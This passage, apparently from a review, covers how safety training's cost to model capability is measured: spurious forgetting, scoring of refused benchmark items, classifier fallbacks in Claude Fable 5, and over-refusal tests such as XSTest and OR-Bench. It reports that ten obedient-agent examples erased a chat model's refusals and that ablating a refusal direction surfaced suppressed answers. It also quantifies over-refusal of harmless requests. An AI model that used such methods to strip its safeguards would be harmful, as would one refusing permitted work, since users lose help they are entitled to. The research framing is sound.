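| What the tester does | If the format changed | If the ability is suppressed | If the ability is damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescores the same replies with a more lenient rule | score rises if the answers were right | no change | no change |
| Rewords the prompt or adds worked examples | score usually rises | score often rises | little change |
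| Retrains the model briefly on other items of the same kind | score rises | score rises | little change |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety training lowers a score from 80 to 50. Lenient scoring brings it to 58, worked examples in the prompt to 70, and brief retraining to 76. Measured against the original 80, 26 of the 30 lost points were recoverable and at most 4 reflect lasting damage. A fair comparison makes the same changes for the baseline model. If the examples and retraining raise the baseline to 85, the remaining gap is 9 points.

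If the score recovers, the ability survived, unless the retraining taught it afresh. A score that stays low is less informative, because the ability may be gone or the tester may not have found the right prompt. Researchers call this search for what a model can do elicitation, and the estimate of lasting damage can only shrink as they get better at it.

### Recovery by prompting and by retraining

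A model must infer its task from the prompt, and further training can bias that inference. After training on thousands of refusals, it may refuse an ordinary arithmetic problem. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) studied forgetting in these terms in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, and found that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. Worked examples also help because they show the model both the task and the form of the answer. Adding them to the prompt would be the obvious next test for Cai and colleagues' models, which were given no examples and did not follow a plain instruction to work step by step.

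Brief retraining gives stronger evidence, provided that it can't supply the missing knowledge. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) met this condition by using fictitious people. The researchers trained a model on the birthdays, employers and other attributes of 100,000 such people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on questions about the original ones fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

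To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues copied the model at many points in the new training, retrained each copy on questions about half of the original individuals, and tested it on the other half. The retraining could not have taught a copy the birthdays of people in the test half. Copies taken during those first 150 steps still scored nearly 100%, and those taken at the end of the new training scored 96%. The scoring was also stricter, because these copies had to match the whole answer, while the 10% figure counts only its first token (a word or piece of a word). The researchers called the effect spurious forgetting. In their account, the model kept its knowledge but lost what they call task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of question.

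The method is less reliable on real benchmarks. Retraining on GSM8K might rebuild a damaged skill, because a model can learn arithmetic from other arithmetic problems, whereas it can't deduce an invented birthday from other people's birthdays. A tester could check by giving the same retraining to a model that never had the skill. If that model stays weak while the safety-trained one recovers, the safety-trained model probably still had the skill before retraining.

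Retraining can also undo the safety training. Zheng and colleagues took Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused every harmful prompt in their test, and trained it on ten examples that cast it as an absolutely obedient agent. Its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then brought the score back to about 99%. Safety behaviour can evidently be lost and regained as easily as recall of a fact. A tester who recovers a lost capability should therefore measure the harmful score again, because the model may no longer be safe.

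Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that both kinds of loss can occur in the same training run. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on new facts and tracked its recall of facts it had learned earlier. In one run, the new facts were randomly assigned employers and cities for invented people. Recall of the old facts collapsed early, partly recovered as the model learned the new ones, even though no old fact reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

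Their explanation starts from the fact that all the new answers lay in one part of the vocabulary, which the old answers did not use. In a simplified model, the internal state for every old fact first moves at the rate

−α × (average error on the new facts)

where α is the degree to which the prompts for different facts resemble one another. All the old facts therefore shift together, towards the new answers. The shift hides the old facts but leaves the differences between them largely intact, so the model can recall them again if the shift reverses. Meanwhile each fact also drifts a little in its own direction, and this drift builds up into the slow, lasting loss.

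To test the idea on OLMo, Palit and colleagues removed the largest component of the change in each weight matrix (the tables of parameters that make up the model). This brought back most of the old facts, while removing a random component of the same size did nothing. In a second run, on real products and their manufacturers, the edit also restored old facts that training alone never brought back. However, it also lowered recall of the new facts, and a similar edit to a safety-trained model might bring back harmful answers.

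Palit and colleagues did not study safety training, so applying their mechanism to it is a guess. However, a dataset such as DirectRefusal, which uses one fixed chain of reasoning, concentrates the new answers in the way their model requires. If the same thing happens there, much of the large loss that Huang and colleagues measured could be recoverable. The curve in the first run also complicates before-and-after comparisons, because a team that stopped training at the lowest point would report a much larger loss than a team that trained for longer.

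### Why the choice of prompt favours one of the two models

When the baseline is a raw pretrained model (a base model), the two models need different prompts. A base model only continues text, so it does best when the answer is the natural continuation of the prompt, such as when several solved questions come before an unsolved one. A chat model is trained to respond to an instruction set between special markers that separate the user's words from its own. It can answer without examples, but it may do badly on a document without markers, or add a polite sentence where the scoring program requires a single letter.

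Using one prompt for both looks fair and usually isn't. These invented scores show how much it can matter:

| Prompt | Base model | Safety-trained chat model | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction with chat markers, no examples | 55 | 68 | −13 |
| Solved examples as plain text | 70 | 62 | 8 |
| The better prompt for each model | 70 | 68 | 2 |

With the first prompt, the capability cost becomes a large gain. With the second, the cost is four times as large as with the third. In a real example, InstructGPT's results on SQuADv2 went from a loss to a slight gain once the prompt included examples. Letting each model use its better prompt is the most defensible choice for measuring what the models can do. The result still depends on how hard the tester searched for prompts, and a team that spends a week on prompts for its own model and an hour on prompts for the baseline will bias it.

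Using an instruction-tuned model as the baseline avoids most of the problem, because both models then accept the same prompt. However, this comparison excludes any capability lost during instruction tuning.

### Reading, translation and common sense under RLHF

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to track performance on several kinds of task during RLHF, used that baseline. It tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on conversations between users and a chatbot, then trained it further on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless replies. Its main method was rejection sampling, in which the language model generates several replies to each prompt, a reward model selects the best, and the language model trains on the selected replies.

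As the reward rose, scores for reading comprehension and for translation from French kept falling. Scores for common-sense questions first rose and then fell, so measurements would have shown a gain early in training but a loss later.

These kinds of task are less distinct than their labels suggest. Lin and colleagues scored reading comprehension by F1 and translation by BLEU, which both depend on the model's wording, but they scored common sense by accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Their common-sense group includes RACE, a multiple-choice reading-comprehension test drawn from school exams. The differences they found may therefore reflect whether the model writes or chooses an answer as much as whether the task tests reading or common sense. InstructGPT's largest losses were also on tasks that require a written answer.

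Lin and colleagues compared many remedies and got the best trade-off from one of the simplest, averaging the parameters of the model before and after RLHF:

averaged model = (1 − a) × model before RLHF + a × model after RLHF

with a between 0 and 1. They then improved on it by choosing a separate value of a for different groups of layers. On Zephyr-7B-β, a public model, this version raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9, translation from 36.6 to 37.2 and common sense from 66.3 to 66.6. The share of replies that GPT-4 preferred to a reference model's also rose, from 8.1% to 9.3%. Mixing in pretraining text, OpenAI's remedy, did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much of it as RLHF data. Lin and colleagues thought the likely reason was that their sample covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining text.

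Averaging a model's parameters from before and after RLHF can't show whether RLHF damaged the model's abilities or hid them, because the older parameters would restore them in either case. A later paper, *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024), reports that averaging during training, by blending each update with the changes from earlier fine-tuning, gave higher rewards and a smaller loss of ability than averaging afterwards.

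### Refusals that hide an answer

A tester can look for evidence of suppression specifically by examining what the model was about to say when it refused. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, using questions about social values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. They put 864 questions from two opinion surveys with 1.53 million responses to 26 models, in English and in local languages. Some prompts asked the model to imagine being a citizen of the country, some asked how an average citizen would respond, and some mentioned no identity.

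Zahraei and colleagues classed 29 questions as sensitive, on topics such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance, and 47 as benign, such as how important family is. The instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. The researchers call this 11.5-point difference a "safety tax", although it compares the same models on two sets of questions rather than two models on the same questions. The difference was largest for ALLaM-7B, a model built for Arabic, at 37.6 points.

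For the answers that models did give, Zahraei and colleagues measured the distance from the average response in that country's survey:

score = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| ÷ length of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 4, an answer of 3 against a survey average of 2 scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. When the model refused, the researchers used the probabilities it gave to each valid answer as the refusal began. If "yes" had a probability of 0.3% and "no" 2.2%, with the rest on words that begin a refusal, they would rescale these to 12% and 88%. They then scored the average of the rescaled distribution the same way.

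On the sensitive questions, the hidden answers scored 0.718 and the freely given ones 0.690. The hidden answers were more accurate in 19 of 23 models with alignment training. Zahraei and colleagues call this the "alignment veto", meaning that the model has formed a reasonable answer but the refusal blocks it.

The difference of 0.028 is small, and the two averages cover different prompts, because a model can't both answer and refuse the same prompt. Models may simply refuse more often on questions where the survey average is easy to guess. When Zahraei and colleagues widened the sensitive group to 222 questions chosen by other language models, the added questions did not show the difference in average scores, though the full distributions still showed the pattern in most of the instruction-tuned models. They also warn that the hidden answer to any single question can shift when the options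 change order or letter, and they don't base any claim on one question.

Their experiments on the models' internals are more convincing. By strengthening or weakening one direction in a model's internal state, they moved its refusal rate anywhere from 0% to 100%, and when they removed that direction, the model gave the answer it had been suppressing. Results from OLMo-3-32B also fit the idea of suppression. Over three successive stages of training, its refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9.3% to 18.6% and then 35.7%, while its score on the questions it did answer went from 0.599 to 0.670 and then 0.667. A test that counted every refusal as a wrong answer would have made this look like a growing loss of knowledge.

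Suppression explains only some of the failures. Zahraei and colleagues sorted the 29 sensitive questions into 11 that models often refused but answered accurately when they did answer, 9 that models answered readily but inaccurately, and 9 with no serious problem. Asking how an average citizen would respond recovered answers to some questions in the first group. It couldn't help with the second group, mostly questions about gender equality, because models were already answering those.

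### A geometric theory of the cost per task

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, proposes a way to predict which tasks will suffer before any safety training takes place. At each layer, a model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to a single direction v in this space, so that moving the state along v makes the model safer. Each task i has a capability direction cᵢ, the direction in which a small move raises the score fastest. All these directions are arrows of length 1, and the tax rate for a task is

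τᵢ = (v · cᵢ)² = cos² θᵢ

where θᵢ is the angle between the safety direction and the capability direction. At 90 degrees the rate is 0, because moving towards safety leaves the task alone. It is 0.03 at 80 degrees, 0.25 at 60 and 1 at 0.

The rate is easiest to interpret through a limit that Young derives. If training can move the internal state by at most B and must leave the task's score unchanged, the largest possible gain in safety is B√(1 − τ). At 80 degrees, this is 98% of the gain possible without the restriction on the score, and at 60 degrees it is 87%.

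For several tasks together, the joint rate is the squared length of the part of v that lies within the space the capability directions span. Adding a task to the set can never lower it. To see why, take the new task's direction and remove whatever the existing directions already cover. If nothing remains, the joint rate stays the same. If something remains, scale it to length 1 and call it u. Since u is at right angles to all the old directions, Pythagoras' theorem gives

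new joint rate = old joint rate + (v · u)²

and a square can't be negative.

How much the rate rises when a task is added depends on the angle between the tasks' capability directions. A task at 60 degrees to the safety direction gives a rate of 0.25 on its own. Adding a second task at 80 degrees to the safety direction raises the rate to 0.25 + 0.03 = 0.28 if the two capability directions are at right angles, but leaves it at 0.25 if they are about 70 degrees apart. Young notes that overlap between tasks can make the joint rate smaller than the sum of the separate rates. Overlap can also make it much larger. If the two directions are only 26 degrees apart, the joint rate is 0.65. In that case, holding both scores fixed also fixes the small difference between the two tasks, and the safety direction depends heavily on that difference.

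The joint rate thus differs from an average benchmark loss, which falls whenever someone adds a benchmark on which the model improved. The joint rate also grows with the number of tasks. Under Young's assumptions, each unrelated task adds an average of 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, so 500 unrelated tasks would add about 0.12 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. Two laboratories with different task sets can't meaningfully compare their joint rates, and the one that tests more thoroughly will tend to look worse.

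### How far the geometry can be trusted

The rate is a squared number, so it can't distinguish a gain from a loss. If the angle is 60 degrees, one unit of movement towards safety raises the task's score by approximately 0.5 units, and if the angle is 120 degrees, it lowers the score by the same amount. Both tasks have a rate of 0.25. Young describes a rate of 1 as meaning that any gain in safety requires a loss of capability, but at an angle of 0 the paper's own equations make safety and capability rise together. The rate makes sense as a measure of how much safety is given up to keep a score exactly the same. It doesn't show whether the score would otherwise have gone up or down, which is usually what a developer wants to know.

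The rate also does not give the size of the change. For a direct move towards safety, the change in capability depends on the cosine, not its square. The rates for the tasks at 60 and 80 degrees differ by a factor of eight, but the changes in their scores would differ by a factor of about three. Young gives every capability direction the same length, so the rate does not reflect how sensitive each task is. The same small change to the internal state may sharply lower the score on one benchmark and barely affect another.

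Cai and colleagues' work suggests that sensitivity matters. Before training, they scored each attention head, a small component that controls which earlier words a model draws on. One part of the score was the angle between the change that safety data would make to the head and the change that general questions would make. Unlike Young's rate, this measure keeps the sign, so it is 0 when the two changes agree and 1 when they are opposite. The other part was how much the model's performance dropped when they switched the head off. They then divided the heads into four groups by score, trained one group at a time, and compared the losses.

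For Llama, the angle alone did not usefully predict the loss on MMLU per point of safety gained (a correlation of −0.13), while the combined score predicted it almost perfectly (0.99). Each correlation is based on only four groups of heads, so neither is precise. On Qwen, training only the quarter of heads with the lowest combined scores gave a GSM8K score of 83.8%, compared with 36.2% for the quarter with the highest, and the first model was also slightly safer. The heads' scores also depended on the task used to calculate them. When Cai and colleagues used GSM8K problems, the lowest-scoring heads were no longer the best ones to train. These results suggest that angles alone leave out something important, though they don't directly test Young's theory, which concerns internal states rather than individual heads.

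Young acknowledges that the theory assumes safety and capabilities behave like straight lines in the model's internal space, and that it holds only for small changes. Safety training that cuts a score by 60 points may not be a small change. The paper contains no experiments. It explains several earlier findings after the fact, but Young says they aren't evidence for the theory, because any theory that lets safety and capabilities range from conflicting to independent would fit them.

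One of those findings comes from *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu et al., 2026), whose method restricts safety training to changes at right angles to the capability directions. By Young's account, capability losses were below 1% on most benchmarks, with exceptions in mathematics and coding. Young interprets the small losses as evidence of tax rates near zero and the exceptions as evidence of higher rates. But under the theory's equations, a change at right angles to a capability does not reduce that capability, however high its tax rate. So either the method did not protect the directions for mathematics and coding, or the straight-line approximation failed there. Inferring a high rate from a large loss is also circular when the rate is supposed to predict the loss.

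Young predicts that as models get wider, the tax rate for each task will fall towards a floor. The floor is zero for tasks that share space with safety only because the model is too narrow to separate them, and above zero for tasks that use the same skills, as persuasive writing and manipulation may. Testing this would require measuring the angles across models of several sizes. Benchmark losses such as InstructGPT's, which grew with model size, can't test the prediction because they also depend on how far the training moved each model.

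Even then, researchers have to choose a metric for calculating the capability direction. If they choose F1, part of the direction will point towards short answers, so wordier answers will appear as a loss of reading ability under the theory, just as they do on the benchmark.

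## How refusals are scored

When a model refuses a benchmark item, it gives no answer to compare with the correct one, so the tester has to decide how to score the refusal.

### Three rules for a refused item

Suppose a model refuses a fraction r of the items and answers a fraction a of the rest correctly. In some products, a fallback model answers when a safeguard blocks the first model. Let f be the fallback model's accuracy on the refused items. The scores below assume r = 8%, a = 70% and f = 60%.

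| Rule | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count the refusal as wrong (strict score) | (1 − r) × a | 64.4 |
| Leave the item out (answered-only score) | a | 70.0 |
| Accept the fallback model's answer (blended score) | (1 − r) × a + r × f | 69.2 |

The baseline model refused nothing and scored 70%. The safety-trained model scored 5.6 points lower than the baseline with the strict score, the same with the answered-only score, and 0.8 points lower with the blended score.

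None of these scores measures what the model could have done with the refused items. If it would have got a share h of them right, its full ability is

(1 − r) × a + r × h

and each rule amounts to a guess about h. The strict score sets it to 0, the answered-only score sets it equal to a, and the blended score sets it equal to f. The strict score is still the right one for a customer who gets nothing when the model refuses, and the blended score for a customer whose product has a fallback. But a researcher who wants to know whether safety training damaged an ability needs h itself, which is usually unknown.

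### Why leaving items out biases the score

The answered-only score differs from the model's full ability by r × (a − h), where r is the share of items refused, a is the accuracy on answered items, and h is the accuracy the model would have had on the refused items. If refusals fell on items at random, h would be about the same as a and the bias would be close to zero. In practice, refusals cluster in particular subjects, which may be harder or easier than the rest.

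A hypothetical benchmark has 80 general questions and 20 virology questions. The baseline model gets 64 of the general questions and 6 of the virology questions right, for a score of 70%. Safety training then teaches it to refuse all the virology questions and changes nothing else. Its answered-only score is 64 out of 80, or 80%, so it appears to have gained 10 points by refusing its worst subject. Its strict score, which counts refusals as wrong, is 64%, a loss of 6 points. If a fallback model answers the refused questions and gets 5 right, the blended score is 69%, a loss of 1 point.

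The bias reverses when the refused items are easy. In Zahraei and colleagues' study of cultural questions, the answers models withheld by refusing scored slightly higher than the answers they gave, so dropping the refused items would slightly understate the models' knowledge.

Dropping items for both models is fairer than dropping them for only one. On the 80 general questions, both models score 80%, so the measured capability loss is zero. That is correct for those questions, but the result no longer covers virology, and a reader who sees only the final number won't know that. How much virology should count depends on what people use the model for.

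### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the two have identical weights. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners and released Fable 5 to the public with added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its output, and the development of leading AI models.

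When a request is flagged in Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The API, the interface programmers use, returns a refusal with a stated reason by default, but the programmer can switch on a fallback. A tester who accepts the defaults will therefore get a blended score from the app and a strict score from the API.

The difference in scores between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how much safeguards lower the score of a fixed model. It doesn't show how safety training affects capability, because both versions had the same training. But it helps isolate the effect of how refusals are scored, because the underlying abilities are the same and Mythos 5's results directly measure what Fable 5 could have done on the items its safeguards blocked.

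Anthropic reported separate percentage scores for the two versions on five benchmarks, with the fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on for Fable 5.

| Benchmark and task | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Difference | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 95.5 | 95.0 | 0.5 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro: harder problems of that kind | 80.3 | 80.0 | 0.3 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: working from a command line | 88.0 | 84.3 | 3.7 | 82.7 |
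| OSWorld-Verified: operating a desktop computer | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0.0 | 83.4 |
| Toolathlon: office and business tasks with many tools | 61.7 | 61.7 | 0.0 | 59.9 |

Of the five benchmarks, only Terminal-Bench shows a clear difference. It is also the only one for which Anthropic's discussion of the results gives the share of trials in which a fallback model took over. Opus 4.8 did so in 20.9% of trials.

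That share bounds the strict score, which Anthropic did not report. Fable 5 finished 79.1% of the trials by itself, so its strict score can't be higher than 79.1%. The minimum is 84.3 − 20.9 = 63.4%, which assumes Opus 4.8 succeeded in every trial it took over. The loss relative to Mythos 5 is therefore 3.7 points with the blended score and between 8.9 and 24.6 points with the strict score. The answered-only score could be anywhere from 80.2% to 100%, so it could show either a loss or a gain.

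The blended loss of 3.7 points is also larger than Mythos 5's 5.3-point lead over Opus 4.8 on the whole benchmark would suggest. If that lead were the same on the diverted trials, replacing Mythos 5 in a fifth of all trials would lower the score by about 1.1 points. The classifiers may have flagged the tasks where Mythos 5's lead is largest, or the handover may have hurt performance, because Opus 4.8 had to continue from wherever Fable 5 stopped. Chance could also explain part of the difference.

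Scores certainly differ by chance between two versions with the same weights. On Toolathlon, Fable 5 solved more tasks at least once in three attempts (68.5%, compared with 66.7% for Mythos 5), while Mythos 5 solved more tasks on all three attempts (58.3%, compared with 55.6%). A safeguard that hands work to a weaker model is unlikely to help Fable 5 solve more tasks, so the differences of 0.3 and 0.5 points on the SWE-bench tests are too small to attribute to the safeguards.

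### The benchmarks with no score for Fable 5

The five benchmarks in the table leave out the subjects where the safeguards intervene most. ProgramBench gives a model a compiled program and its documentation and asks it to rebuild the source code. Anthropic reported 84–93% for Mythos 5 and 79–88% for Opus 4.8, depending on how many working sessions the model had. It reported no separate score for Fable 5, because Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers block this kind of task. If they block every task, Fable 5's strict score is 0, its blended score is about the same as Opus 4.8's, and its answered-only score is undefined, because there are no answers to average.

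Anthropic also measured a drop for Fable 5 on FigQA, a test of reading figures from biology papers, and attributed it to classifiers flagging the images. The model could still read the figures, as Mythos 5's score of 88.9% without tools shows.

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack, with up to 16 steps to complete. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. In the version of the test that prompted models to keep trying, Mythos 5 completed an average of 10.75 steps and Opus 4.8 completed 5.56. Anthropic left Fable 5 out of the system card's cybersecurity results because it performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 when flagged requests fall back to that model. Judging by those two models' scores, the safeguards with this fallback remove about half of the model's performance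 on this benchmark. They remove more without it. Anthropic's launch announcement includes a graph of cybersecurity tests in which Opus 4.8 did not answer flagged requests, and Fable 5 made no progress on them. Defenders who want to test their own software lose this ability too, although many people would not count the blocked work as lost capability because blocking it is the purpose of the safeguards.

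None of the three scoring rules would have detected one of the original safeguards. At launch, Anthropic's safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop competing models changed the model's capabilities while it was running, instead of blocking the request. The model still answered, so a tester would have counted no refusal and recorded any worse answers as ordinary mistakes. Anthropic replaced this safeguard within days with a fallback to an Opus model. Any score for Fable 5 therefore applies only to the version of the safeguards in place during the test.

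### What outside testers reported

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs independent benchmarks, tested Fable 5 before its release with the fallback switched on. The model came first on the company's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, with a blended score of 64.9. Opus 4.8, the fallback model, answered in about 8% of tasks, most of them science questions. The share was 9% on both Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, and AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. It was only 2% on GDPval-AA, a set of professional tasks such as writing documents and spreadsheets.

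Fable 5's blended score on Humanity's Last Exam was 53%, and Opus 4.8 was more than 7 points behind. If Opus 4.8 got about 45% of the questions diverted to it right, roughly its score on the whole exam, it contributed 4 of the 53 points. Fable 5 would then score about 49% if diverted questions counted as wrong (the strict score) and about 54% if they were excluded (the answered-only score). Fable 5 would stay ahead under every rule, but the strict score would cut its lead roughly in half.

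This 53% is 6 points below the 59.0% that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5 on the same exam without tools. Most of that gap may come from differences in how Anthropic and Artificial Analysis ran and graded the exam, rather than from the safeguards, because Opus 4.8 also scored lower in the Artificial Analysis test (less than 46%) than in Anthropic's (49.8%).

Another testing company, Vals AI, published both a blended and a strict score. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares them:

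| Test | Blended score | Strict score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14 | 74.92 | 0.22 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18 | 55.56 | 37.62 |

On GPQA Diamond, the change of scoring rule moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Fable 5 must have refused between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions, because Opus 4.8's correct answers to the refused questions are worth 37.62 points and Fable 5 answered at least 55.56% of the questions itself. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore at least 89%, though a reader who saw only the strict score might conclude that the model was poor at science.

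The scoring rule hardly changes the overall index because the classifiers evidently block few of its tasks. If Opus 4.8 succeeded on 70% of the diverted tasks, a difference of 0.22 points would mean that those tasks make up about 0.3% of the index. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. The scoring rule can therefore have almost no effect on an index even when the model refuses nearly all questions in some subjects.

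Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, reports separate pass rates for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and for diverted tasks, in which Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, close to the 23.8% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%, and the composite was 22.0%, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5. According to the article, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, but diverting that share would give a composite of 21.0%, while a composite of 22.0% implies that about 15% were diverted. The evaluators may have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently, or weighted the tasks unequally.

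The testers ran Fable 5 through Claude Code, which recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a log but not in the reply. Separating the tasks by model therefore took some work. Anyone who didn't check the log could have credited Fable 5 with answers from Opus 4.8.

Results would be easier to compare if testers published three numbers for each subject: the share of items refused, the accuracy on the rest, and the fallback model's accuracy on the refused items. Readers could then calculate whichever score they needed.

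### Did the 5.1 versions change the picture?

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a blended score of 66, with safety-flagged requests going to either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. These fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens. This doesn't mean that fallbacks had halved since June, when Artificial Analysis counted tasks instead of tokens, because a diverted task can be much shorter or longer than average. The June and September scores aren't directly comparable either, because Fable 5 is now listed at 62 instead of 64.9, so the index had evidently changed.

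The fallback model has also improved, which matters more. Diverting items to it lowers the blended score by the difference between the two models on those items. Opus 5 scored 63 on the index, 3 points below Fable 5.1. If Opus 5 replaced Fable 5.1 on a tenth of tasks chosen at random, the blended score would fall by 0.3 points. As the fallback model catches up, the blended score becomes less useful for detecting how often the safeguards intervene.

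Cybersecurity remains an exception. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cybersecurity tests, so a customer whose cybersecurity request falls back to Opus 5 still loses a lot of capability.

### Tests made to catch over-refusal

A refusal is a mistake only if the request was harmless. Researchers call this mistake over-refusal and test for it with requests that look dangerous but aren't.

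Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built XSTest, the best-known early test for unnecessary refusals. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types. Many contain a word that might trigger a refusal, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Another 200 prompts are similar in form but unsafe. They are needed because a model that answered everything would score perfectly on the safe prompts alone.

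XSTest sorts replies into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, in which the model declines but gives some of the information anyway. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts with the system prompt that Meta had originally recommended (standing instructions placed before the conversation), and 14% without it. More than half of the full refusals with the system prompt therefore depended on instructions that anyone could delete, and a tester who attributed all of them to safety training would have overestimated its effect.

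Developers soon become familiar with a set of 250 handwritten prompts. OR-Bench (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to produce 80,000 prompts in ten categories. The models wrote harmful requests and rewrote them into harmless ones that still sounded suspicious, and other models filtered out any they judged unsafe. OR-Bench also has a harder set of about 1,000 prompts, selected because several large models had refused them, and 600 harmful prompts for comparison. Among the models tested, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9.

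Refusal rates on OR-Bench's harder set will be far higher than in ordinary use, because several models had to refuse a prompt for it to be included. Language models also decided which prompts were harmless, so some of the apparent over-refusals may be reasonable. FalseReject (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 16,000 prompts in 44 categories, with model replies that developers can use as training data. It reports that over-refusal persisted among the 29 models tested.

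Developers also run private tests. Anthropic gives its models harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, covering 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5 refused 0.03% of them and Fable 5 refused 0.01%. With the system prompt for Anthropic's consumer app, Fable 5 refused 0.49%.

These rates seem hard to reconcile with the model's refusal of at least 37.6% of the questions on GPQA Diamond. One possible reason is that the prompts may include little graduate-level chemistry. The scoring rule may also contribute. Anthropic ran this test with Fable 5's switching mechanism active and counted the prompts that the model declined to engage with. If a classifier blocked a harmless question and Opus 4.8 answered it, the test presumably would not have counted a refusal, because the user got a reply. The low rate is good evidence that such prompts seldom go unanswered, but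 not that the classifiers seldom block harmless requests.

### More safety data in Llama 2

The Llama 2 paper (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) contains an early experiment on whether average performance reveals over-refusal. Meta's researchers trained six versions of the model on the same helpfulness data, about 900,000 examples, and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety examples.

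As the safety data increased, the models handled harmful prompts better, and their average helpfulness, measured by a reward model's score, stayed about the same. But the researchers noticed in conversation that versions with more safety data had become more cautious, so they also counted false refusals, using a classifier they had trained to recognise them.

More safety data raised the false-refusal rate on two sets of prompts. On the ordinary helpfulness set, the rate rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight in roughly 16,000 prompts, which is too small a change to visibly affect an average. On 210 borderline prompts, written to look unsafe when they were not, it rose from 15% to 27%. One of these prompts asked about "Christmas crack", a sweet.

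### What a general benchmark can reveal

A general benchmark has the same limitation as Meta's ordinary helpfulness set. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a model would average 0.25 refusals across the 500 problems in MATH-500, and about four runs in five would contain none. The score on such a benchmark can therefore stay the same despite a large increase in over-refusal on borderline requests.

General benchmarks can detect over-refusal in two situations. In the first, refusals spread to plainly harmless work. For example, one of Cai and colleagues' models declined to calculate a babysitter's pay. In the second, the benchmark covers a subject that the safeguards treat as dangerous, as GPQA does. In both cases the tester has to record refusals separately, because accuracy alone can't distinguish a refusal from a wrong answer.

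Some tests make refusal impossible. For multiple-choice questions, testers often don't let the model write a reply and instead count the listed answer it gives the highest probability as its choice. A model that would refuse every question in conversation can still get a high score this way. This method is useful for finding out what the model knows, since it comes close to measuring h, but it doesn't show whether a user would get the answer.

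Over-refusal tests have the opposite weakness. They contain so many borderline prompts that they find refusals efficiently but can't show how often an ordinary user will meet one. If 1% of a user's requests are borderline and the model refuses 27% of those, it refuses about one request in 370. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in under 5% of sessions on average. It also said that most requests about biology and chemistry would fall back to Opus 4.8, so a biochemist could meet the safeguards every day while many other users never did.

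## Losses that average accuracy does not show

Two models with the same overall accuracy can get different questions right. They can also differ in how well their confidence matches their results, how varied their answers are, and how often they succeed given several attempts.

### Items lost and items gained

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and a model gets 700 right both before and after training.

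| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 580 | 120 |
| Wrong before | 120 | 180 |

The model has lost 12% of the items and gained another 12%, while its accuracy has stayed at 70%. Sample-wise forgetting (F) is the share of items that a model answers correctly before training and wrongly after it. Backward transfer (B) is the share that it answers wrongly before and correctly after. The other items don't affect the score, so

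accuracy after − accuracy before = B − F

The capability cost is therefore F − B, but the two scores alone don't determine F or B. After SafeChain training, for example, R1-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 83.4% to 83.6%, a gain of one problem. The model got 82 problems wrong after training, and before training it could have solved none of them, all of them, or any number in between.

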